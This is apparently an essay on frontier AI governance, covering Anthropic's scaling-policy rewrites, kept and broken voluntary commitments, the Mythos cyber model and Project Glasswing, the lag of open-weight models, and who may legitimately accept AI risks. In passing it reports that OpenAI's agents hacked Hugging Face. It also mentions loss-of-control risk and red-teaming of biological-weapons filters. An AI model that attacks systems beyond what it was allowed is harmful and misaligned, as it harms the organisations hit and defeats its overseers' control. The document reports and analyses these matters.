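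In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Mengesha writes that companies in general find precise triggers unattractive because false alarms damage their credibility and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed.

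Anthropic also thought one company might be unable to meet the old policy's strictest requirements on its own. The research institute RAND has said that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly.

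Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

The worked example shows roughly how much that argument can justify. The precaution costs $100 million and removes $600 million of expected damage. If some of that benefit disappears because customers move to a careless rival, the precaution is still worth its cost to society until five-sixths of the benefit is gone. A pause that achieved the same reduction for $500 million would stop being worthwhile once one-sixth was gone. Competition is therefore a good reason to hesitate over long pauses but a poor one for skipping cheap safeguards. Anthropic's revision roughly fits this reasoning, since the company kept the safeguards it already had and gave up its promise to pause.

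For each danger, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) lists both what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk reliably low.

The gap between the lists is widest for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to speed it up further. It thinks a developer at that point should be able to make a strong case that neither a leading state's hackers nor any employee, including the chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for this stage is more modest. It will do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, use AI to search them for trouble,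 and submit its published risk reports to outside review. It says it cannot by itself guarantee that AI this advanced is safe.

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when every competitor that has one can make a strong case that its model is safe and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Several companies are close to one another in capability, so neither situation seems likely soon.

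In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, think that dropping its commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a gloomy report. They also worry that other companies, many of which copied the original policy, will weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

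Yet they came to view the change more favourably. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones, and they had always doubted that the company would pause. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have been expensive. They concluded that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have taken the old policy for a binding one.

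The incentive not to declare that a threshold has been met is weaker now, but it hasn't gone. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its July models. After reviewing the report with access to private data, METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had now met the threshold for automated research. It based this on what it expected from future models, and said its newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

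ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, on the day the outside review came out, that it may have hurried this along, though the company was already preparing its own analysis. He also admitted that Anthropic had redacted a lot of METR's findings on what was driving the speed-up, partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid showing others how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on this, as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

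### The record on voluntary promises

Other promises have had mixed results. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company may guard its models well without describing how, so the scores probably understate what the companies did, but outsiders can't rely on promises they have no way to check.

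Sixteen companies made another set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed, but neither had published a framework by the time of the Future of Life Institute's 2026 review. Google had published one, but in March 2025 it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model about three weeks before the document describing the model's safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul promises, and the company replied that it was honouring them.

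Builders have done worst at keeping expensive promises. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come close to providing a fifth.

Builders have a better record of keeping less demanding promises. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it found only small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. The policy's February 2026 rewrite introduced a list of public safety goals, which the company does not treat as binding. One was to build a system that finds ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*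 records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but it had published the goal and the date in advance.

The institute's AI Safety Index is the best-known comparison of whole companies. Outside experts grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, the safety framework and plans for controlling AI smarter than people. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for its plans to control superhuman AI, although several were trying to build it. By the 2026 edition, some of the leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

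Reviewers have to rely largely on what companies publish or tell them, so the ranking favours companies that write a lot about safety. This makes the low grades of the top-ranked companies more significant, because those companies had ample opportunity to show what they had done.

European carmakers made more effort to cut emissions under a law than under a promise. In 1998 they promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, but the 2008 average was about 154. In 2009 the European Union passed a law that required 130 grams by 2015 and fined companies that missed their targets. The industry met the target two years early. But emissions on the road fell by much less than emissions in the official laboratory tests, because some of the manufacturers' effort had gone into doing well in the tests.

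### Builders that held back

Builders do sometimes give up money for safety. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, and Anthropic finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but did not release it until after ChatGPT came out. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports a list of costly choices that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in reply to a critic, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz agrees these choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

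Anthropic went further in the autumn. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it postponed the start of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company did this in the month of its initial public offering, when a delay could easily have put off investors.

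Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The shorter wait matches the company's general approach of doing only part of what it thinks necessary until its competitors have to do the rest too. Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

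Companies have reasons to be careful that don't appear in Shavell's formula, such as recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the worked example, the developer with capped liability skipped the precaution because taking it would have lost the company $40 million. The developer would take the precaution if the good reputation it earned by doing so were worth more than that in recruits and customers.

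But a company can improve its reputation only through precautions that people can see. Reputation also matters less to a company whose customers don't care about precautions, or one that publishes its model for anyone to download.

Asking for binding rules is another sign that a builder takes a risk seriously. It can also serve the builder's interests, because a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of being careful. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence was too weak. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and governments agreed on them the next year. In March 1988, days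 after a scientific panel confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont said it would stop production. It hoped to sell the substitutes, which cost more and would have struggled to compete with the old gases without a ban.

Amodei now asks for a law covering every frontier developer. His critics doubt that Anthropic would accept a strict one. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, objected that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

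A builder can also change its position on regulation before any law passes. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked US senators to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. Two years later he told a Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be disastrous.

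## Whether outside parties can plan in time

Builders can withdraw promises and change their minds about regulation, so outside parties have reason to make their own plans. But a plan has to be ready before the harm arrives, and AI models improve within months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually clear warning of a new danger. The next six months probably provide the best evidence so far of how quickly banks, governments and software companies can prepare.

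### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company decided not to offer it to the public. It had found thousands of serious flaws, with some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

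Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find and exploit software flaws. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, repeats the company's explanation that the skill emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Engineers with no security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. A builder that discovers an ability only after it has emerged can't give outsiders much notice, even if it wants to.

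Anthropic gave the model to defenders first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

By 2 June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). When they repair shared software, everyone who installs the update benefits. A clinic whose firewall runs on OpenBSD benefited from the OpenBSD repair without needing to know about Glasswing.

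Repairs went much more slowly than discoveries. In mid-April, Sullivan & Cromwell reported that less than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found had been fixed. In June, Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. Until someone repairs a flaw, an attacker who finds it can still use it.

### Who was left out

Anthropic mostly chose organisations whose software many others rely on. This was a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it left out most of the organisations that only use software. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented power, water and healthcare, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

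Banks outside the first group worried too. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that on 1 May Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the US Federal Reserve, said banks of all sizes were concerned about access. At the end of the month Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said British banks had still not worked out how to get access.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longest for access to Mythos, Anthropic's cyber AI model. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported on 12 May that most of the companies with access were American. According to The Next Web, Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, but no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access.

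Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing at the end of May, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The two sides then argued over terms for months, and a US order in June restricting foreign access made agreement harder. On 10 September, 156 days after Glasswing was announced, the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a later version, Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

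Access alone would not have made the EU ready for a major crisis. Officials in its AI Office reportedly thought the office had too few staff and too little authority to respond to one, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

### What outsiders did for themselves

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell briefed the heads of five of the largest American banks in person. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend, but his bank was already a Glasswing partner. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, notes that the meeting produced no rules, public statement or written record.

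A private meeting on the first day warned the banks' chief executives quickly, but each bank's staff then had to work from what their chief executive remembered. The article proposes that regulators decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend, and afterward send each participant a confidential written summary for its board. This would cost very little. Extending the meetings to energy and healthcare companies, which got no such briefing in April, would also help.

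British authorities acted more slowly but in public. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) records. They told financial firms to repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, automate some of that work, check the outside software they depend on, be able to recover quickly from an attack, and make sure their boards understood the danger. The FCA noted on publication that the statement set no new expectations.

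That note helps explain how the authorities managed it in 38 days. British regulators began discussing rules on surviving disruption in 2018, and the rules took effect in 2022. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could keep important services running through a severe disruption. The authorities therefore needed only to explain how Mythos affected firms' existing duties.

Companies without access to Mythos could also prepare. Sullivan & Cromwell advised its clients to list all their software, install fixes faster, separate their systems so that one break-in can't spread, and improve their monitoring. The firm acknowledged that none of this was new. Kutler and Weldon reported that some banks set up command centres to decide which fixes came first. But Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer at M&T Bank, told them that most institutions had no system for handling so many flaws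 and nobody clearly responsible for how quickly they were fixed.

### Fallback systems for banks

The most ambitious proposals came from the Bank of England. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, admitted, "We were surprised this Spring, and we should be prepared for further technology surprises." She thought stronger defences were essential but not enough, because some attacks will succeed and rushed repairs can cause failures. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

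Breeden wanted authorities to treat the failure of several firms at once as more likely, and to test for it. She also asked whether banks need fallbacks, such as having one bank take over another's basic services during a disruption. She cited Ukraine, where the central bank started a programme in 2022 to keep a network of branches open through power cuts. Important firms might instead have to keep a completely separate backup, or be able to rebuild their main systems from bare machines.

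The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild its computer systems in 2017, after the NotPetya attack wiped them. It reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, partly by luck. The only surviving copy of a vital directory was in its Ghana office, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the attack reached it.

A bank with a working fallback would not need to know which model had helped an attacker, so the plan would still work even if the regulators guessed wrong about AI. But Breeden was only asking questions and did not announce any rules. A large bank would probably need years to build a second set of core systems, so a fallback would help more against later surprises than against Mythos.

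She also looked at future dangers. If many trading firms used AI agents that reacted to events in the same way, the agents could turn a fall in prices into a crash. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause this herding. It may also study controls that would halt trading across a whole market.

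### The deadline set by open-weight models

Anthropic can choose who uses Mythos, but that protects defenders and gives them time to prepare only until somebody publishes the parameters of an equally capable model. By June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believed that anyone could confine these abilities to well-meaning users, according to Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Breeden quoted the agencies' warning that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

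Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that does about as well as a new open-weight one. Britain's AI Security Institute did this with hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier. It matched a model almost seven months older in a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-run bank.

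In May, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in general ability at four months. In October, Lee and Barry's (2026) *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only hacking ability. The most recent estimate, in Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, covers general ability.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
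| AISI, 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Raschka's figure depends on the day he measured it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its developer published the parameters on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day. He counts only publicly available closed models, so a company may have reached the same level earlier in private. The hacking estimates matter more here, and they don't show a steady trend.

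Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long followed open models, thinks Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the one that reached Mythos's level. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) implies that Z.ai published it by about the start of September. If he is right, the first Glasswing partners had about five months to prepare, the organisations that joined in June had about three, and ENISA got access at about the time anyone could download a comparable model.

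Repairs create their own, shorter deadline, because attackers can study them to learn what was wrong. Developers of the Firefox browser publish repairs in its public code before users receive them in an update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave these repairs to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker copy files from the victim's computer. Lambert points out that the attacker would still have to bring people to that page. But an organisation that installs updates once a month now takes a bigger risk than it did a year ago.

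### October 2026

In late October, software makers and security firms disclosed so many serious flaws at once that some people called it "Black October". The worst included two in PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Details leaked early, and PHP's developers had to schedule emergency repairs, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

*PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix came out. Attackers also took over 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Palo Alto Networks was one of Glasswing's launch partners, so access to Mythos did not guarantee that a company's own products were safe.

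The damage was smaller than many people had feared. Attempts were widespread, but Hacktron found far fewer confirmed break-ins, because an attacker has to adapt the PHP attack to each target. The best closed models could do that within hours, but the open models Hacktron tested could not, so GLM-5.3 and its rivals may still fall short of Mythos on the hardest work. Investigators found signs that the firewall attackers had used AI tools, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack.

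Earlier in October, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's parameters had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. After Black October he mostly stood by this but admitted he was nervous. The limited damage could mean that Anthropic overstated the danger, or that defenders used their five months well. Nobody knows how many of the flaws they repaired would otherwise have led to attacks, so we can't tell from these events which explanation is right.

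### Who would lead in an emergency

Governments have handled cyberattacks for decades, so they probably did better in the Mythos case than they would with a less familiar threat. Mengesha and colleagues, who tested methods for choosing which abilities a government should build, judged that existing institutions could partly cope with AI-assisted cyber or biological attacks. They thought governments were much less ready for a loss of control over an AI, or for somebody using AI to seize power.

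A 2016 U.S. presidential directive divides the work after a major cyberattack among federal agencies. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the intelligence agencies share what they know. It would be much less clear who was in charge if a developer lost control of a model without an obvious attack, because no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous threshold.

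American preparedness also varies by industry. Bessent and Powell could reach most of the country's largest banks through a single meeting. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, many run by small towns, so no official could gather all their managers that way. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems during routine inspections. Three states and two industry groups sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction within eight months.

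In June 2024 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran the government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies. It ran a second that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025, so some of those who took part in the exercises may have left.

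Britain has several bodies that would each handle part of an emergency. The National Cyber Security Centre deals with attacks, the AI Security Institute tests models, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the response to large emergencies. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, nothing yet turns the existing predictions and scenarios about advanced AI into a statement of what a government must be able to do.

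The Cabinet Office's 2026 review covered all 23 of the government's abilities to respond to emergencies, and for the first time a "red team" looked for weaknesses in its conclusions. This is a good way to find gaps in general preparedness, but Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's national risk register treats AI as something that gradually worsens other risks, not as a possible emergency in itself. The government has also published scenarios for AI in 2030, but they don't set out what officials would have to do in them.

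### Planning for the wrong pandemic

A country can name a leader, write a plan and still be unprepared. In July 2024 the first report of the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 concluded that the United Kingdom had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011 for influenza, focused on coping with the illness once it had spread and gave little thought to preventing the spread. Ministers abandoned most of it when Covid-19 arrived.

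In 2016 British officials rehearsed for an influenza pandemic in a large exercise called Cygnus, which showed that the country could not cope with a severe outbreak. By mid-2020 the government had acted on fewer than half of the lessons, partly because it had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. A smaller exercise in 2016 simulated a coronavirus outbreak and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but the main plan stayed the same.

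The Inquiry also criticised the practice of assigning each type of emergency to a lead department, and recommended abolishing it for emergencies that affect the whole country. The Department of Health led pandemic planning, but it could not plan for closed schools or a shut-down economy. This complicates the idea of naming one lead institution for each kind of AI crisis. A cyberattack that shut hospitals, banks and power stations would need a lead body that could direct several departments.

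Even a plan for the wrong event can be useful. After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency law for an influenza pandemic that became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. South Korea did better by preparing for outbreaks in general. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed its law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, when it had fewer than 20 known cases.

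Regulators could repeat Britain's mistake with AI by preparing only for cyberattacks because Mythos drew attention to them. Breeden warned in June that her list of concerns could change within a year.

### Whether AI moves too fast

Some people think AI improves so quickly that any outside plan will be out of date before it is finished. Breeden cited estimates that by 2024 the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, that length would grow 64-fold in the two years European law gives an authority to write an emergency plan for a chemical plant. Emergency rules don't necessarily solve the problem. After a 2021 cyberattack shut the Colonial fuel pipeline in the eastern United States, regulators issued security orders within weeks and then spent two years revising them, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

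These examples are strong evidence against plans written for a particular model, but much weaker evidence against plans for keeping services going. A hospital that loses its records needs paper forms and working backups whoever attacked it, so its plan needs to change only as fast as the hospital does.

Outsiders can also save time by settling terms of access before the next warning. ENISA and Anthropic spent more than three months arguing over such terms after the danger was public. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply to in advance, and it moved the Glasswing members into the most specialised level. In its open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI asked governments to speed up such programmes and to pay for cyber defence at hospitals and water utilities. It said AI companies should also contribute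 money and practical help.

These programmes still depend on the builder's consent, and sometimes on its government's. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first outsiders to test Mythos, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either. Outsiders have more control over open-weight models, because nobody can take away a copy they already have. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the company's investigators tried to use closed models, but the safeguards mistook their work for an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They then used open-weight models to help finish the investigation.

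Open-weight models can also be cheap. AISI estimates that one run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though the DeepSeek model got less far. A water company could use an open-weight model to check its own systems every week. Its tools would be some months behind the best, which is a serious weakness against a state's hackers but much less of one against ordinary criminals, who mostly have to use the same tools.

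The objection is strongest where the work takes years. Five months is too short for a town to replace the control equipment in its water plant or for a bank to build a second core system. If the gap in hacking ability fell to the 64 days that Raschka measured for general ability, many outsiders would still be negotiating access when attackers got a comparable model. Those outsiders would have to start the slow work without waiting for a builder's warning.

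## Who may decide which risks are acceptable

Outsiders who prepare early are still preparing for a level of danger that someone else chose. In September 2026, OpenAI's leaders decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and the hospitals and water companies that might be attacked had no part in the decision. Even if the leaders judged the risk well, being good at measuring a danger doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on other people.

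Suppose a company and a town agree that a proposed plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, an average of one death every ten years. The plant would also create 400 jobs. Both sides can accept these figures and still disagree about building it, because the owners would get the profit and the neighbours would get the danger. More research wouldn't settle the argument. The Transformer article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that private companies should not decide which risks society has to bear.

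People impose risks on one another every day without asking, as drivers do to pedestrians. But drivers keep to speed limits that a legislature set and can change, so the argument from legitimacy requires only that somebody accountable to the public set the limit. It leaves open which public body that should be. At Shoreham the county, the state and the federal government all had elected leaders, and they wanted different things. The question is harder for AI, because Australians have no vote over anyone who supervises OpenAI.

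The usual reply is that elected bodies are ignorant, slow or captured. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, quoted by Chalfant (2026) in *Debatable*, says governments are so far behind on AI that they often don't know what questions to ask, and that rules written without the industry's knowledge could do harm. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politicians to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Capture means that an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it. A Townhall column, *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

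These complaints are serious, but they concern how well public bodies decide. Even a badly run government may be the only body entitled to decide. Ignorance is the most damaging of the three complaints, because people can't meaningfully accept a risk they don't understand. In 1976, one city found out how much its residents could learn about a risk.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

A year after the Asilomar conference, Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments in the second-highest of four federal risk classes. Some Harvard biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July 1976 the city council asked the universities to hold off on the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the pause.

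The city manager then appointed eight residents to a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. None of them worked on recombinant DNA. The chairman ran a heating oil business, and the others included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a nun. The city asked them whether the experiments would endanger public health in Cambridge, not whether altering genes was right or who would profit from it.

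The board met for more than 100 hours and questioned scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended unanimously that the research go ahead under the federal rules and some additional ones, including a city biohazards committee and health monitoring for laboratory workers. It also wrote that the value of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept that risk. In February, about seven months after the pause began, the council passed an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city, whereas the federal rules applied only to federally funded research.

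Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology resumed work. In 1981 Cambridge adapted the ordinance for companies. Biogen opened there soon afterwards, and the city grew into one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. Most of that growth was due to the two universities, but the ordinance didn't drive the industry away, as some scientists had predicted it would.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can master a technical question in a few months. But they had advantages that a similar panel on AI would lack. The scientists who disagreed lived nearby and argued in public, the government had just published detailed rules to build on, and no company was keeping its results secret. Seven months was also an acceptable delay in 1977, but Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models take about that long to catch up with closed ones at hacking.

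### When the builder pays for the study

Cambridge paid for its own review, but the money for studying a technology's effects more often comes from the people building it. This was the case in the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA. When James Watson took charge of the National Institutes of Health's part of the project in 1988, he announced that some of its budget would go to ethics. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications began in 1990 with about 3% of the budget. Its share soon rose to 5%, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993.

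The programme paid for much useful work. In 1995 its working group helped draft recommendations against health insurers' use of genetic information, which Congress partly adopted in 1996 and went well beyond in 2008. But its grants supported research on how to live with the project's results, and nobody in the programme could delay the sequencing. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the working group, resigned in 1996 after disputes over its budget and independence. She later recounted that Watson had said he wanted a group that would talk a lot and get nothing done. He may have been joking, but a programme that couldn't stop anything could easily have turned out that way.

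The fixed share still gave the ethics program some protection. Once Congress had set the 5%, a genome scientist who disliked a study couldn't retaliate by shrinking the program's whole budget. The builder was also a public agency, which had to answer to Congress every year.

The OpenAI Foundation has neither feature. It received about 26% of OpenAI in a 2025 restructuring and appoints the company's board. According to Zaremba, it is finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience and expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research. He wants some of the work to support independent institutions that evaluate models.

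A hospital that uses a grant to protect its computers gets the same protection whoever pays. The source of the money matters more when a grant pays an institution to judge whether OpenAI's models are safe, because the Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the company's value, and a finding that OpenAI should stop training would threaten both. That doesn't show that any grantee will judge OpenAI leniently. The Foundation could reduce the worry by giving evaluators a large sum once, with no later decision about renewal, and letting them choose their own questions instead of picking the topics itself, as it does now.

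### The office Congress closed

Public funding frees assessors from the builder's influence but makes them dependent on politicians. In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to tell its members what new technologies might do. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. The office wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to genetic testing. Its defenders say that one of its reviews, of a Social Security Administration computer purchase, saved $368 million, about 17 times what the office cost in its last year.

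In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who doubted that President Reagan's planned space-based missile defence could protect the country. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, and the office refused after having other experts review it. Many conservatives never forgave the office. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 and wanted to cut Congress's own spending, they ended the office's funding of roughly $22 million a year. Members also complained, fairly, that its reports took too long, often more than a year.

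Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could restore the office by funding it again. Attempts to do so have failed, though the Government Accountability Office set up a science and technology team in 2019. For 23 years Congress had advice that no builder paid for, then lost it through a single spending decision. The genome programme had less freedom but lasted, partly because its funding was part of a project that Congress wanted.

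The office and the genome programme could only advise, but the 2026 dispute over AI is about the power to stop a company.

### A power to block, and its first use

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the US government regulate the most capable AI models much as it regulates aircraft. Outside testers would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He wanted the law to limit this power to those four dangers and guard against political favouritism, because he trusts neither companies nor governments with full control of AI.

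Days later, the government used such a power without those limits. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June asking for a voluntary system of reviews. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, the order expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

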